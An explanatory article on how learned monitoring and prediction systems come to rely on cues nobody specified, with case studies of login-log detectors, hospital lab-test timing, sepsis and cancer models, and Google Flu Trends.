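# Undesigned predictive capabilities in monitoring systems

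## What it means for a monitoring system to predict something nobody specified

A monitoring system records events or measurements over time and turns them into alerts, scores or summaries. Data centres, hospital wards and card companies all use such systems. *Monitoring distributed systems*, an O'Reilly chapter on how Google monitors its own computers, defines monitoring as gathering and displaying live figures about a system, such as counts of queries and errors, and an alert as a notice meant for a human to read. A monitoring system normally has a specification, which is a written statement of what it should detect, from which data, and for what purpose.

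Some monitoring systems also learn from the records they keep. These systems may predict the intended outcome from a signal nobody chose, or contain information about something nobody designed them to predict.

### One login log, two detectors

Many Linux machines keep a file called auth.log, which lists who logged in, who tried and failed, and who took administrator rights. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) built a small test network around one such file. One machine attacked the machine that kept the log, and two detectors analyzed the same events.

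The first detector, Wazuh, applies rules that people wrote. Its rule 5710 fires when someone tries to log in under a username that does not exist, and it fired 644 times during the tests. Rule 5715 fires on every successful login, and it fired 54 times. Anyone can read these rules and work out what an alert means and what the rules won't detect.

The second, OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, has no rule about usernames. Its algorithm follows a stream of numbers, such as failed logins per interval, and grades each new value by how far it departs from the values before it. Nobody specifies how many failures are too many. It can therefore flag an attack that no rule covers, but it cannot distinguish malicious anomalies from harmless ones. If an attacker keeps up a steady pace for long enough, the attack may also become part of the baseline. People still chose what to count, so only part of this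 detector is learned.

Learning did not make it better. Henshaw and Karmakar wrote up 75 scenarios from the log and labelled 51 of them suspicious. Wazuh missed 35 of the 51 and OpenSearch missed 38. (Their overall accuracies were 52.0% and 49.3%. A program that flagged everything would have got 68%, because the researchers deliberately stocked the set with attacks, so these figures are a poor guide to an ordinary office network.)

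Written rules are still the norm in monitoring. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that research on monitoring individual machines has favoured machine learning, while security teams still rely heavily on rules they can interpret and tune. The engineers in the Google chapter likewise avoided "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the EU's AI Act, makes roughly the same distinction, excluding systems that only execute rules people defined and treating the capability to infer as a key characteristic of an AI system.

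Suppose a company goes further than OpenSearch and gives a neural network the whole log, with each past session labeled "break-in" or "harmless". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter as their example. People label old e-mails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns which patterns go with each label.

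Labels cost money, so the company might hide the next line of the log and train the network to predict it. This is called self-supervised learning, because the training target comes from the data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model trained this way to fill in the missing word in sentences like "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody tells the company's network which parts of the log matter, whether it trains on labels or on hidden lines.

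### Three things "undesigned" can mean

**A cue nobody chose.** A network can have the target and output its designers specified and still rely on a cue, meaning a property of the input, that nobody chose. Suppose a company trains a network to flag break-ins, but every break-in in the training log came from a contractor's security drill, always held on a Tuesday afternoon. The network may have learned to flag Tuesday afternoons. If it had instead learned to detect evenly spaced login attempts, which often indicate a script, that cue would be equally undesigned but much more useful. A cue that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut.

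Before a neural network scores a session, it converts the session into a list of numbers called a representation. An analyst could train a small classifier, called a probe, on these lists to predict which employees work nights. If the probe is accurate on sessions that were not in its training data, the representation encodes shift work, even though the network was built to detect intruders. This does not show that shift work affects the break-in score, because the network's final step may not use that information.

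**A new use.** The personnel department takes three years of the same log and trains a model to predict who will resign. The record is the same, but it now serves a different purpose. Monitoring data have long been reused this way. The Google chapter mentions that they also feed business analytics and the analysis of security breaches. Models get new uses too, above all foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends. The European Commission separates this from the system's internal objective, such as answering questions with few errors. A new use departs from the intended purpose even where the computation stays the same.

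The claim that "nobody specified it" is easy to overstate for encoded attributes and new uses, because someone still chose what to predict. The analyst decided to look for night work and had a staff rota to supply the labels. The personnel department chose resignations and had the list of leavers. Nobody specified which features of the log would predict these outcomes. The attributes people find therefore depend on the labels they happen to have, and a representation may contain any number of others that nobody has the means to look for.

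### "Emergent" in the sense of undesigned

Capabilities like these are often called "emergent", but the word is ambiguous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a capability is emergent if developers did not design it but discovered it in a trained model. In the second, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, though some researchers dispute that this happens. Only the first meaning matters here, because a small model trained once at one size can rely on a cue nobody chose without any sudden jump in ability.

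Bommasani and colleagues use "emergence" for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They describe it as growing in stages. In early machine learning, people defined the features and the system learned from data how to combine them. In deep learning, which works on raw inputs, the system learned the features as well. With foundation models, whole functions also emerged from training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

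It is less clear how broadly to apply the word "emergent". CSET's explainer counts every ability of a neural network as emergent, since programmers design only the structure and the training algorithm. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by contrast, notes that engineered systems rarely get the label, because people design or train them to produce a target behaviour. Both uses are reasonable, but neither helps much in sorting cases. The specification is more useful, since it included the break-in score as a target but nothing about Tuesday afternoon.

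Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues that a neural network's predictive capacity is only "weakly" emergent, meaning that the numbers inside the network and the rules by which they interact fully determine it. This holds even if people can't say what those numbers stand for. If Kim is right, an undesigned prediction always has a source in the data or the training, so it makes sense to look for it.

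### What a score measures, with six patients

To find out whether a model works, developers set aside part of their records before training, called held-out data, and test the model only on that part. In the login example, the company might train on 80% of its sessions and test on the other 20%. A good result shows that the model did more than memorise the training sessions.

A common way to express the result is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the idea. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* gives the definition for patients who do or do not return to hospital. Pair every patient who returned with every patient who did not, and count the pairs in which the returning patient has the higher score:

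AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

This example has six invented patients and two invented models. Model 1 uses blood results, and Model 2 uses the hour at which staff ordered the tests.

| Patient | Returned to hospital? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| D | no | 0.70 | 0.20 |
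| E | no | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| F | no | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. Under Model 1, patient A outranks D, E and F, which gives three correct pairs. B and C each outrank E and F but fall below D, which adds four more. Seven correct pairs out of nine is an AUROC of 0.78. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would reach 1.

Model 2 ranks three pairs correctly for A, one for B and three for C, which is also seven out of nine. The two models have the same AUROC, but they use entirely different cues and make errors on different patients. If the hospital sent an alert for every score above 0.65, Model 1 would trigger alerts for A and D, and Model 2 for A and C. If the hospital changed its testing rota next month, only Model 2's predictions would become less reliable.

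### Why the score does not identify the cue

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training looks for a model with a low average error on data from the same source as its training data. Usually many models come close to the lowest error. Held-out data come from that same source, so all of these models pass when tested on them. Nothing in the procedure favours a model that uses blood results over one that uses the clock, and the choice can depend on an accident such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which several features would each allow 100% accuracy on the training set.

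A fake-news collection comes very close to that extreme. Classifiers trained on it routinely score about 99% on held-out articles. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier using only each article's topic label. It made no errors, because the real and fake articles had no topic labels in common. Verma then tested three models trained on the article text on a separately built collection of political claims. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, even though one of them had scored 0.9995 out of 1 in validation on the original collection.

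In a natural dataset, people can always dispute which cue caused a model's errors, but experimenters can avoid the dispute by planting the cue themselves. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), models trained on images whose texture predicted the label scored well when texture and label agreed, but often failed when they conflicted.

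So identifying a cue requires a test that changes the input. D'Amour and colleagues ran several on a hospital monitor that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have theirs measured in a routine morning panel, but staff often order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The hour of a test therefore partly reflects how worried the staff were.

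The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, which differed only in random seed and type of network unit. On held-out patients, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and deleted blood tests not directly related to the kidneys, performance dropped and the versions diverged. They compared two versions that differed only in seed. When they moved early-morning records to the night, one version switched from "at risk" to "not at risk" at 1,700 points and the other at 1,663. The two versions had only 646 of these points in common.

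An obvious remedy is to remove the timestamp. D'Amour and colleagues tried this in a preliminary ablation, an experiment that removes one input or component and measures the change in performance. The model retrained without the timestamp scored 36.8, slightly above all the versions that had it. But a probe attached to the new model still recovered the time of day with 85% accuracy, so other entries in the record, perhaps the mix of tests ordered, evidently carried the hour as well. The score therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the time of day.

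The ablation showed that the model did not need the timestamp to reach its score, but not that it had stopped depending on the hour. The researchers chose the probe's target and supplied the true times. The probe found the hour in the model's representation but did not establish whether the risk score depends on it. Testing that would require changing the pattern of test orders in the new model's input and checking whether its predictions change.

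## Hospital records in which the time of a test predicts survival

The kidney monitor that D'Amour and colleagues tested used the hour of a blood test as a cue, and the hour partly reflected how worried the staff were. Two years earlier, in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), the Harvard researchers Agniel, Kohane and Weber had measured how well such timing predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and tried to predict which of them would still be alive three years after that period ended.

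They studied 272 types of laboratory test. These were all the tests with a numeric result that staff had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year, apart from HIV tests. For each patient and each test they picked one order at random, which gave them almost 8.9 million observations.

The first experiment did not use the test results. For each test, a model received only the patient's age, sex and race and whether the test had been ordered. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), ordering the test had a statistically significant association with survival, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Ordering a test was usually associated with worse survival, most strongly for blood gases. For 22 tests, it was associated with better survival. These include cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups, so the patients who get them are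 presumably in fair health.

### Timing against results

The second experiment compared how well a test's timing and its result predict survival. Agniel and colleagues again started from age, sex and race. One model added the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low, another added only the hour and the day of the week, and a third added all of these. The models fitted a curve to each variable, because a straight line would miss cases where very low and very high values are both dangerous.

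For 210 tests, the researchers could also run a version of the analysis that included a patient's previous test and the time between the two. For 36 of these tests, neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the remaining 174, or 68%.

That 68% is the paper's best-known figure, but it depends heavily on the interval between tests. The interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, against 56 for the value of the result and 47 for the hour. When the models had only one order, and so no interval, the hour was best for 104 tests and the value for 106. How soon a doctor repeats a test seems to predict survival better than the hour of the test does.

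The white blood cell count, a common test for infection and other illness, shows how large the effect can be. Among patients with a normal count from a 4 am test, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Survival was lowest, at 78.9%, among patients who had a normal result less than a day after their previous count.

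These are raw survival rates. Early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from people already admitted to hospital, and adjusting for that explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. Some blood values follow a daily rhythm, so the hour may also reflect a little biology. Agniel and colleagues kept their models deliberately crude so they could compare two kinds of information, one test at a time. A model that also had diagnoses, drugs and smoking habits might gain much less from knowing the hour.

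### How a worry gets into the record

Suppose a nurse calls a doctor at 3:40 am because a patient looks grey and confused. The doctor examines the patient, suspects an infection and orders a white cell count. The hospital's computer stores the patient's number, the test's name and the time, but has no field for the doctor's concern. The result comes back normal, and the patient dies some months later.

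A developer then trains a model on thousands of such records, each labelled with whether the patient survived. Patients with tests ordered in the early hours die more often, so the model learns to give them higher risk scores. The developer didn't program in what a 4 am order means on a ward. The model learned to use the order time, which is the only trace of the doctor's judgement in the records.

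Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, in which the result of the test is worthless and the hour is not.

| | Tested by day | Tested at night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 20 of 400 died | 20 of 100 died | 40 of 500 died (8%) |
| Abnormal result | 20 of 400 died | 20 of 100 died | 40 of 500 died (8%) |
| All | 40 of 800 died (5%) | 40 of 200 died (20%) | 80 of 1,000 died (8%) |

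Patients with an abnormal result die exactly as often as the others, so a model that ranks patients by result has an AUROC of 0.5. A second model ranks patients tested at night as more likely to die than those tested during the day. The 80 patients who died and the 920 who survived make 73,600 pairs. In 30,400 of these, the patient who died had a night test and the survivor a day test, so the ranking is correct. In another 36,800, both had their tests in the same part of the day, and these ties count as half. The second model's AUROC is therefore 48,800 out of 73,600, or 0.66.

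Suppose the hospital then moves the routine tests of 600 daytime patients to 5 am, so that the results are ready for the morning round. If 5% of them still die, the night group grows to 800 patients with 70 deaths, and the day group shrinks to 200 with 10. The AUROC of the test hour falls to 0.54, although nobody's health has changed.

### Intensive care, where the night looked safer

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues did a similar study in intensive care, *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality* (2019). They used the records of about 52,000 adults at a third Boston hospital and looked at 12 blood tests from each patient's first 24 hours in the unit. For each test, they trained one model on the result alone and another on the result, the hour of the test, the number of times staff repeated it, and the time since admission.

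In patients held back from training, the extra variables improved the AUROC for nine of the 12 tests. Glucose improved the most, from 0.555 to 0.630. Timing helped only modestly overall, as ten of the 12 changes were smaller than 0.03.

For ten of the 12 tests, samples from between midnight and 6 am were associated with the lowest mortality. The white cell count was one of the ten, yet in the other study, from the same city, a white cell count at those hours was a bad sign.

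Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Close monitoring at night may catch trouble early enough to treat it, and doctors tend to stop treatment when a patient has little chance of survival, which could leave dying patients with fewer tests. Routine may also matter, because intensive care units test patients around the clock and a 4 am sample need not mean that anyone was worried. None of these explanations is proven. Whatever the cause, a model that had learned from the first two hospitals to treat night tests as a sign of danger would have been wrong about most of these tests in the third hospital's intensive care units.

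The fact that staff did not order a test also helped to predict the outcome, which statisticians call informative missingness. Patients with no glucose or sodium measurement in the first 24 hours had the highest mortality of any group for those tests, while for albumin and bicarbonate, the untested patients had the lowest. Researchers often fill in missing values with estimates or exclude those patients, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an assessment of how ill someone is should take into account which values are missing. Insurance databases may list tests without their results, and Agniel and colleagues suggest that if a doctor repeated a test soon afterwards, the first result was probably abnormal.

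### Models built from what staff did

A model might predict well with orders as its only data from the ward. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. The bills list what staff did and used on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests and an aspirin, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. Troponin tests check for heart damage, and a hospital bills for them whatever the result, but the order shows that somebody suspected a heart attack.

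The researchers compared their models with published ones that had used full medical records:

| Outcome | AUROC, billing records | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison put the billing models at a disadvantage. They covered hundreds of hospitals, while the full-record models were tuned to two. They also used data from only the first calendar day, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of data.

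However, the scores do not reflect clinical judgement alone. The models also used each patient's age, insurance and route into hospital, and simpler models using only that kind of information achieved most of the same performance. Bills also mix deliberate orders with routine ones, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could not separate the two. They did show that a model can come close to a respectable published score without any measurements of the patient's body. They propose that developers treat such scores as a minimum to beat before offering a model as a guide to individual treatment.

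Some records contain much stronger evidence of the outcome than a doctor's suspicion. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same admission, with an AUROC of 0.976. The most important codes included cardiac arrest and brain death. Hospitals generally finalise diagnosis codes after the patient has left, so a model used on the ward would not have them in time. Yet 37 of 92 studies that made same-admission predictions from one popular hospital database used such codes.

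### A sepsis model, before and after doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a company that makes medical-records software, sells a model that scores patients for sepsis risk every 20 minutes. The model is among the most widely used of its kind in US hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

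Their idea was to vary which predictions count. A patient has sepsis, for the purposes of such a study, from the moment the record meets a formal definition. But doctors often act before then. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps to show how severe the illness is). A model that can see those orders can "predict" what the doctor already suspects. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score within three different windows:

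| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. About 5% of its flags were correct, roughly the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from a flag at that stage.

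The strictest cut-off may be too strict. A lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in nearly half of the cases, and a doctor who has ordered one may still be undecided about treatment, so an alert at that moment could help. Kamran and colleagues also tested a less strict cut-off, which counted every prediction made before the first antibiotics or fluids, and found an AUROC of 0.55. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, so some of the drop may be unrelated to doctors' suspicions.

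Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. Both claims can be true, because an alert can prompt staff to act faster even if a clinician already suspects the illness. In that case, the benefit comes from the reminder, and the AUROC of 0.87 is not evidence for it.

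The usual test, which counts everything before the formal onset of sepsis, is also lenient because clinicians may want to start treatment well before then. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and marked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a point seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis, so a model that predicted sepsis six hours before that definition was met could still be too late for when clinicians would have begun treatment.

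### What testing patterns add to a cancer model

By 2026 some developers were building models with this problem in mind. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 2.8 million blood values from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or ovarian cancer. It predicts which of 162 complications, such as kidney disease or a fungal infection, will first appear in a patient's record within two years.

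The researchers took several steps to limit what the network could learn from doctors' decisions to order tests. They used only 39 routine measurements, leaving out tests that doctors order on a particular suspicion. They averaged repeat tests from the same day. A second network filled in every missing value, so the first network could not distinguish real measurements from filled-in values. It could still use the number of days with tests and the gaps between them.

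To measure the predictive value of those remnants, Lübberstedt and colleagues built a model that used only the counts and the time span. Its average AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full network. Without using any blood values, the model achieved nearly two-thirds of the full network's improvement over random guessing, which would score 0.5.

Sick people have both more tests and worse values, so the two kinds of information overlap, and we can't conclude that two-thirds of the network's skill comes from counting tests. To check what the network itself relies on, the researchers shuffled the measurements, so that a sodium value might arrive in the input meant for albumin, but left the testing pattern unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.57. The network therefore depends heavily on the values, even though another model could predict fairly well from the pattern alone.

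The researchers also checked whether the blood tests were part of the work-up for a diagnosis that doctors were about to record. When they left out every complication recorded within 90 days of the last test, the score for death was almost unchanged (0.696 against 0.697), but the score for bacterial infections dropped by 0.062. Some of that drop is expected, because infections come and go within weeks and a test from three months earlier reveals little about them. Overall, the cancer model holds up better than the sepsis model did, though the two studies used different cut-offs and the Munich network had no treatment data to rely on.

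### Real information, or an echo

Agniel and colleagues interpret the timing of a test as real information about the patient. A 4 am order reflects a doctor's experience, an examination and a hunch, which the record usually doesn't hold in any other form. Timing also adds information to the result. In their two-test models, timing and results together predicted survival better than either alone for 127 of 210 tests. They therefore object to treating such patterns as noise.

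The other reading is that the model is, in the phrase of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, "looking over" the clinician's shoulder. It reports a suspicion back to the person who had it. (Kohane and Weber are authors of both papers, so these are hardly rival camps.)

Which reading matters depends on who receives the prediction. A manager planning beds and staff for the next week has not examined the patients, and can learn something new from a model that combines the concerns of a hundred doctors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for this kind of planning. The doctor who ordered the 4 am test learns much less unless the model adds something that the order did not already reflect, and an AUROC over a whole hospital stay cannot show whether it does. The Michigan test comes closer, because it measured how well the score performed before anyone had acted.

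A prediction that reflects a doctor's concern can also mislead once the doctor is no longer concerned. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because a patient might have a dangerous condition, then rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still shows a high risk because it has learned that this order goes with bad outcomes.

### Why the signal can fade once staff use it

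The doctor in that example may well respond to the high score by ordering more tests to find out what is behind it. In the record, these orders look the same as earlier ones. But an unusual order in the training data meant that a person had seen something wrong, while a new one may only mean that the model gave an alert. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that the data can drift in this way from what the model learned, though they did not measure how often it happens.

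In the invented hospital, 200 patients had night tests and 40 of them died, so the model learned to predict a death rate of 20% for patients tested at night. Suppose its alerts then prompt staff to test another 200 patients at night who are no sicker than the daytime group, and 10 of them die. The night group now has 50 deaths among 400 patients, a rate of 12.5%, so the model overstates the group's risk by more than half. If the model counts the new test orders as evidence of risk, it may also raise the scores of the patients it caused staff to test.

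Good treatment lowers the death rate further. If the alerts lead doctors to save 20 of the original 40 patients who would have died, the night group has 30 deaths among 400, or 7.5%. The model then looks badly wrong, partly because its alerts helped save patients. Retraining it on the new records would teach it that patients tested at night are at fairly low risk, when their risk was low because doctors responded to the alerts.

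A low score can also weaken the cue. A doctor who is uneasy about a patient but sees a reassuring score may leave the test until morning. The record then contains no night order, and the score stays low.

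## Search logs that tracked influenza and then went wrong

Hospital signals can fade because staff respond to the predictions. A signal can also fade because the company that keeps the record changes the product that generates it. This may have happened to Google Flu Trends, a free public service that ran from November 2008 to August 2015. It used the words people typed into Google to estimate how much flu was going around.

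The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. This is a rough measure of flu activity. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) notes that flu-like illness does not necessarily rise and fall with actual infections. The CDC figures also came out one to two weeks late, while Google could produce an estimate within about a day from the search log it kept to run its search engine.

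Monitoring flu was a new use for the search log. Google's engineers chose the target, the CDC's percentage, but let a program choose the cues.

### How a program chose 45 queries

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) counted each of the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008 by week and by state. They divided each count by all searches in that state that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an epidemic.

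The model is a single line:

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + ε

I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in a given week, Q is the share of searches that use the chosen queries, α is a number fitted to the data, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and using it keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. When the shares are small and α is close to 1, doubling Q roughly doubles the estimate of I.

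To choose the queries, the program fitted this formula with one query at a time as Q, separately in each of nine regions, for a total of 450 million models. In each region, it fitted the formula on 96 of the 128 weeks of data, compared its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32, and rotated the weeks until all had been used in the comparison. It then ranked the queries by their average correlation across all regions. A correlation of 1 means that two series move exactly in step, and 0 means no linear relationship.

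The program used no prior knowledge of flu. The researchers left irrelevant queries in because they feared losing useful ones, and because they reasoned that the method was invalid if the queries at the top of the list had nothing to do with flu.

Adding up the top 45 queries gave the best fit on held-out weeks, and all 45 concerned flu or something close to it, such as cold remedies, antibiotics and complications. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high school basketball and, at number 81, "oscar nominations". These 19 made up more than half of the search volume for the 55.

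The finished model had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures over the weeks used to fit it. Over 42 later weeks that the researchers had held out, the average correlation was 0.97, and no region fell below 0.92.

### How far luck and winter can go

With 50 million candidates and only 128 weeks, some queries will match flu by luck. To see how well, suppose that every query were random noise, unrelated to flu, and that each week were independent of the last. The best of 50 million such series should lie about 5.49 standard deviations above zero, because a normal variable exceeds that value once in 50 million draws. For n weeks, a standard approximation then gives:

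best correlation ≈ tanh(5.49 ÷ √(n − 3))

With n = 128, this is 0.46. A query picked in advance would do that well by luck about once in 50 million tries, so a search through 50 million queries should turn up roughly one that does.

Ginsberg and colleagues guarded well against this kind of luck by requiring a query to fit all nine regions. If the noise in each region were independent, the best average correlation would drop to about 0.16, so pure chance can't explain a correlation of 0.90.

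But real weeks are not independent. Flu cases and many searches rise and fall over months, so each week largely repeats the one before. If the 128 weeks held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the same formula would give 0.87 for a single region.

A shared seasonal pattern raises the correlation further, even without luck. Suppose that the same yearly winter peak accounts for 70% of the variation in flu and 80% of the variation in basketball searches, and that the rest of each series is unrelated. (These shares are invented.) The correlation is then √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.75. If 100,000 queries were like this, the best match would also follow some of flu's remaining ups and downs in a given region by chance, and its correlation would reach about 0.84.

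Testing nine regions does little to filter out queries that merely follow the winter, because winter comes to all nine at about the same time. The 42 held-out weeks don't help much either, because they came from another ordinary flu season, in which such queries could have scored well again.

### A pandemic in spring

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, began spreading through the United States. Flu Trends hardly registered it. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the service's estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons. These are the peaks for its two worst failures:

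| Outbreak | Area | Official peak | Flu Trends peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Spring 2009 | Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Winter 2012–13 | United States | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Winter 2012–13 | Mid-Atlantic states | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The national estimate for spring 2009 never rose above the normal level for that time of year. The model's training data included no weeks outside the flu season, because the CDC had supplied no figures for them.

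In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the CDC investigated what had gone wrong. They report that queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume. These queries had followed flu closely in earlier seasons, but during the pandemic people made fewer of them than expected from the level of flu-like illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still kept pace with it. The team suggests that the new virus's complications, the time of year and changes in when people seek care may all have contributed.

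The model's search terms were about illness, but many were only indirectly related to flu. Searches for bronchitis are a much more reasonable cue than searches for basketball, but they too may help track flu mainly in an ordinary winter.

Google began using a new model in September 2009. It used about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu", compared with 14% in the original model. Its estimates for the spring wave correlated at 0.945 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the original. But the new model had been trained on data from those weeks, so the result doesn't show whether it would have detected the outbreak.

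Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic as a whole. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation is the wrong measure. Suppose the true figures for four weeks are 1%, 2%, 4% and 2%, and a model estimates 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.1%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model has missed most of the outbreak. It would also be 1 if every estimate were double the true figure.

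### Two years of overestimates

The new model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, it signalled the start of the national epidemic eight weeks early, estimated the peak three weeks late and overestimated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.7.

Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage changed how people searched and when they saw a doctor. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that searches by worried healthy people could inflate the estimates. News coverage may well explain part of the 2012–13 peak, but it is a poor explanation for errors that lasted two years.

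A change in the search engine fits that pattern better. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches to its users, and in February 2012 that people who searched for a symptom such as "fever" or "cough" would now see possible diagnoses. Such features would encourage searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold, and these searches correlated closely with the service's errors.

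Search suggestions can inflate the model's estimate. If 1,000 people with flu each search for their symptoms once, and 400 of them then click on Google's suggested search for "flu treatment", the log contains 1,400 flu searches instead of 1,000. With α close to 1, the estimate rises by about 40%, although nobody else has fallen ill.

The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check which ones had risen. Seasonal matches and changes to the search engine may have contributed to different failures. A model that had partly learned to detect winter would miss an outbreak in spring, but that alone would not make it overestimate flu for two years.

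Either kind of error could persist because nothing corrected it during the season. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that Google used the CDC's data only to train the model once a year. Training may have been even less frequent, since *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists no revisions between 2009 and August 2013.

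### Search data with official counts

The failures discredited Flu Trends more than they did search data. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combined searches with the CDC's past figures. They refitted it every week on the previous two years of data. The model dropped queries that contributed nothing and weighted the rest separately, whereas Flu Trends had added all its queries together. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 candidate queries each week.

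They compared the typical size of each method's errors with that of a very simple method, which repeats the CDC's figure from the week before:

| Method | Error, 2009–2015 | Error, 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's CDC figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flu Trends alone | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures from the last three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| ARGO (searches and CDC figures) | 0.61 | 0.69 |

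Over the whole period, Flu Trends was more than twice as far off as a method that needs no model. But ARGO did much better than the model that used only recent CDC figures, so the search data improved its estimates. Searches are most useful when flu changes suddenly. When H1N1 appeared in 2009, ARGO's estimate was at first too low, because past seasons gave no reason to expect flu in May. A week later, the refitted model gave more weight to searches, which corrected the error.

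Kandula and Shaman show that the flawed Flu Trends estimates were still useful. They corrected each week's estimate using the official figures and Flu Trends estimates from the preceding three weeks, which cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. They also point out that critics had judged Flu Trends against final CDC figures, which aren't available until later. The corrected estimates were closer to those final figures than the CDC's initial figures, which are based on incomplete reports.

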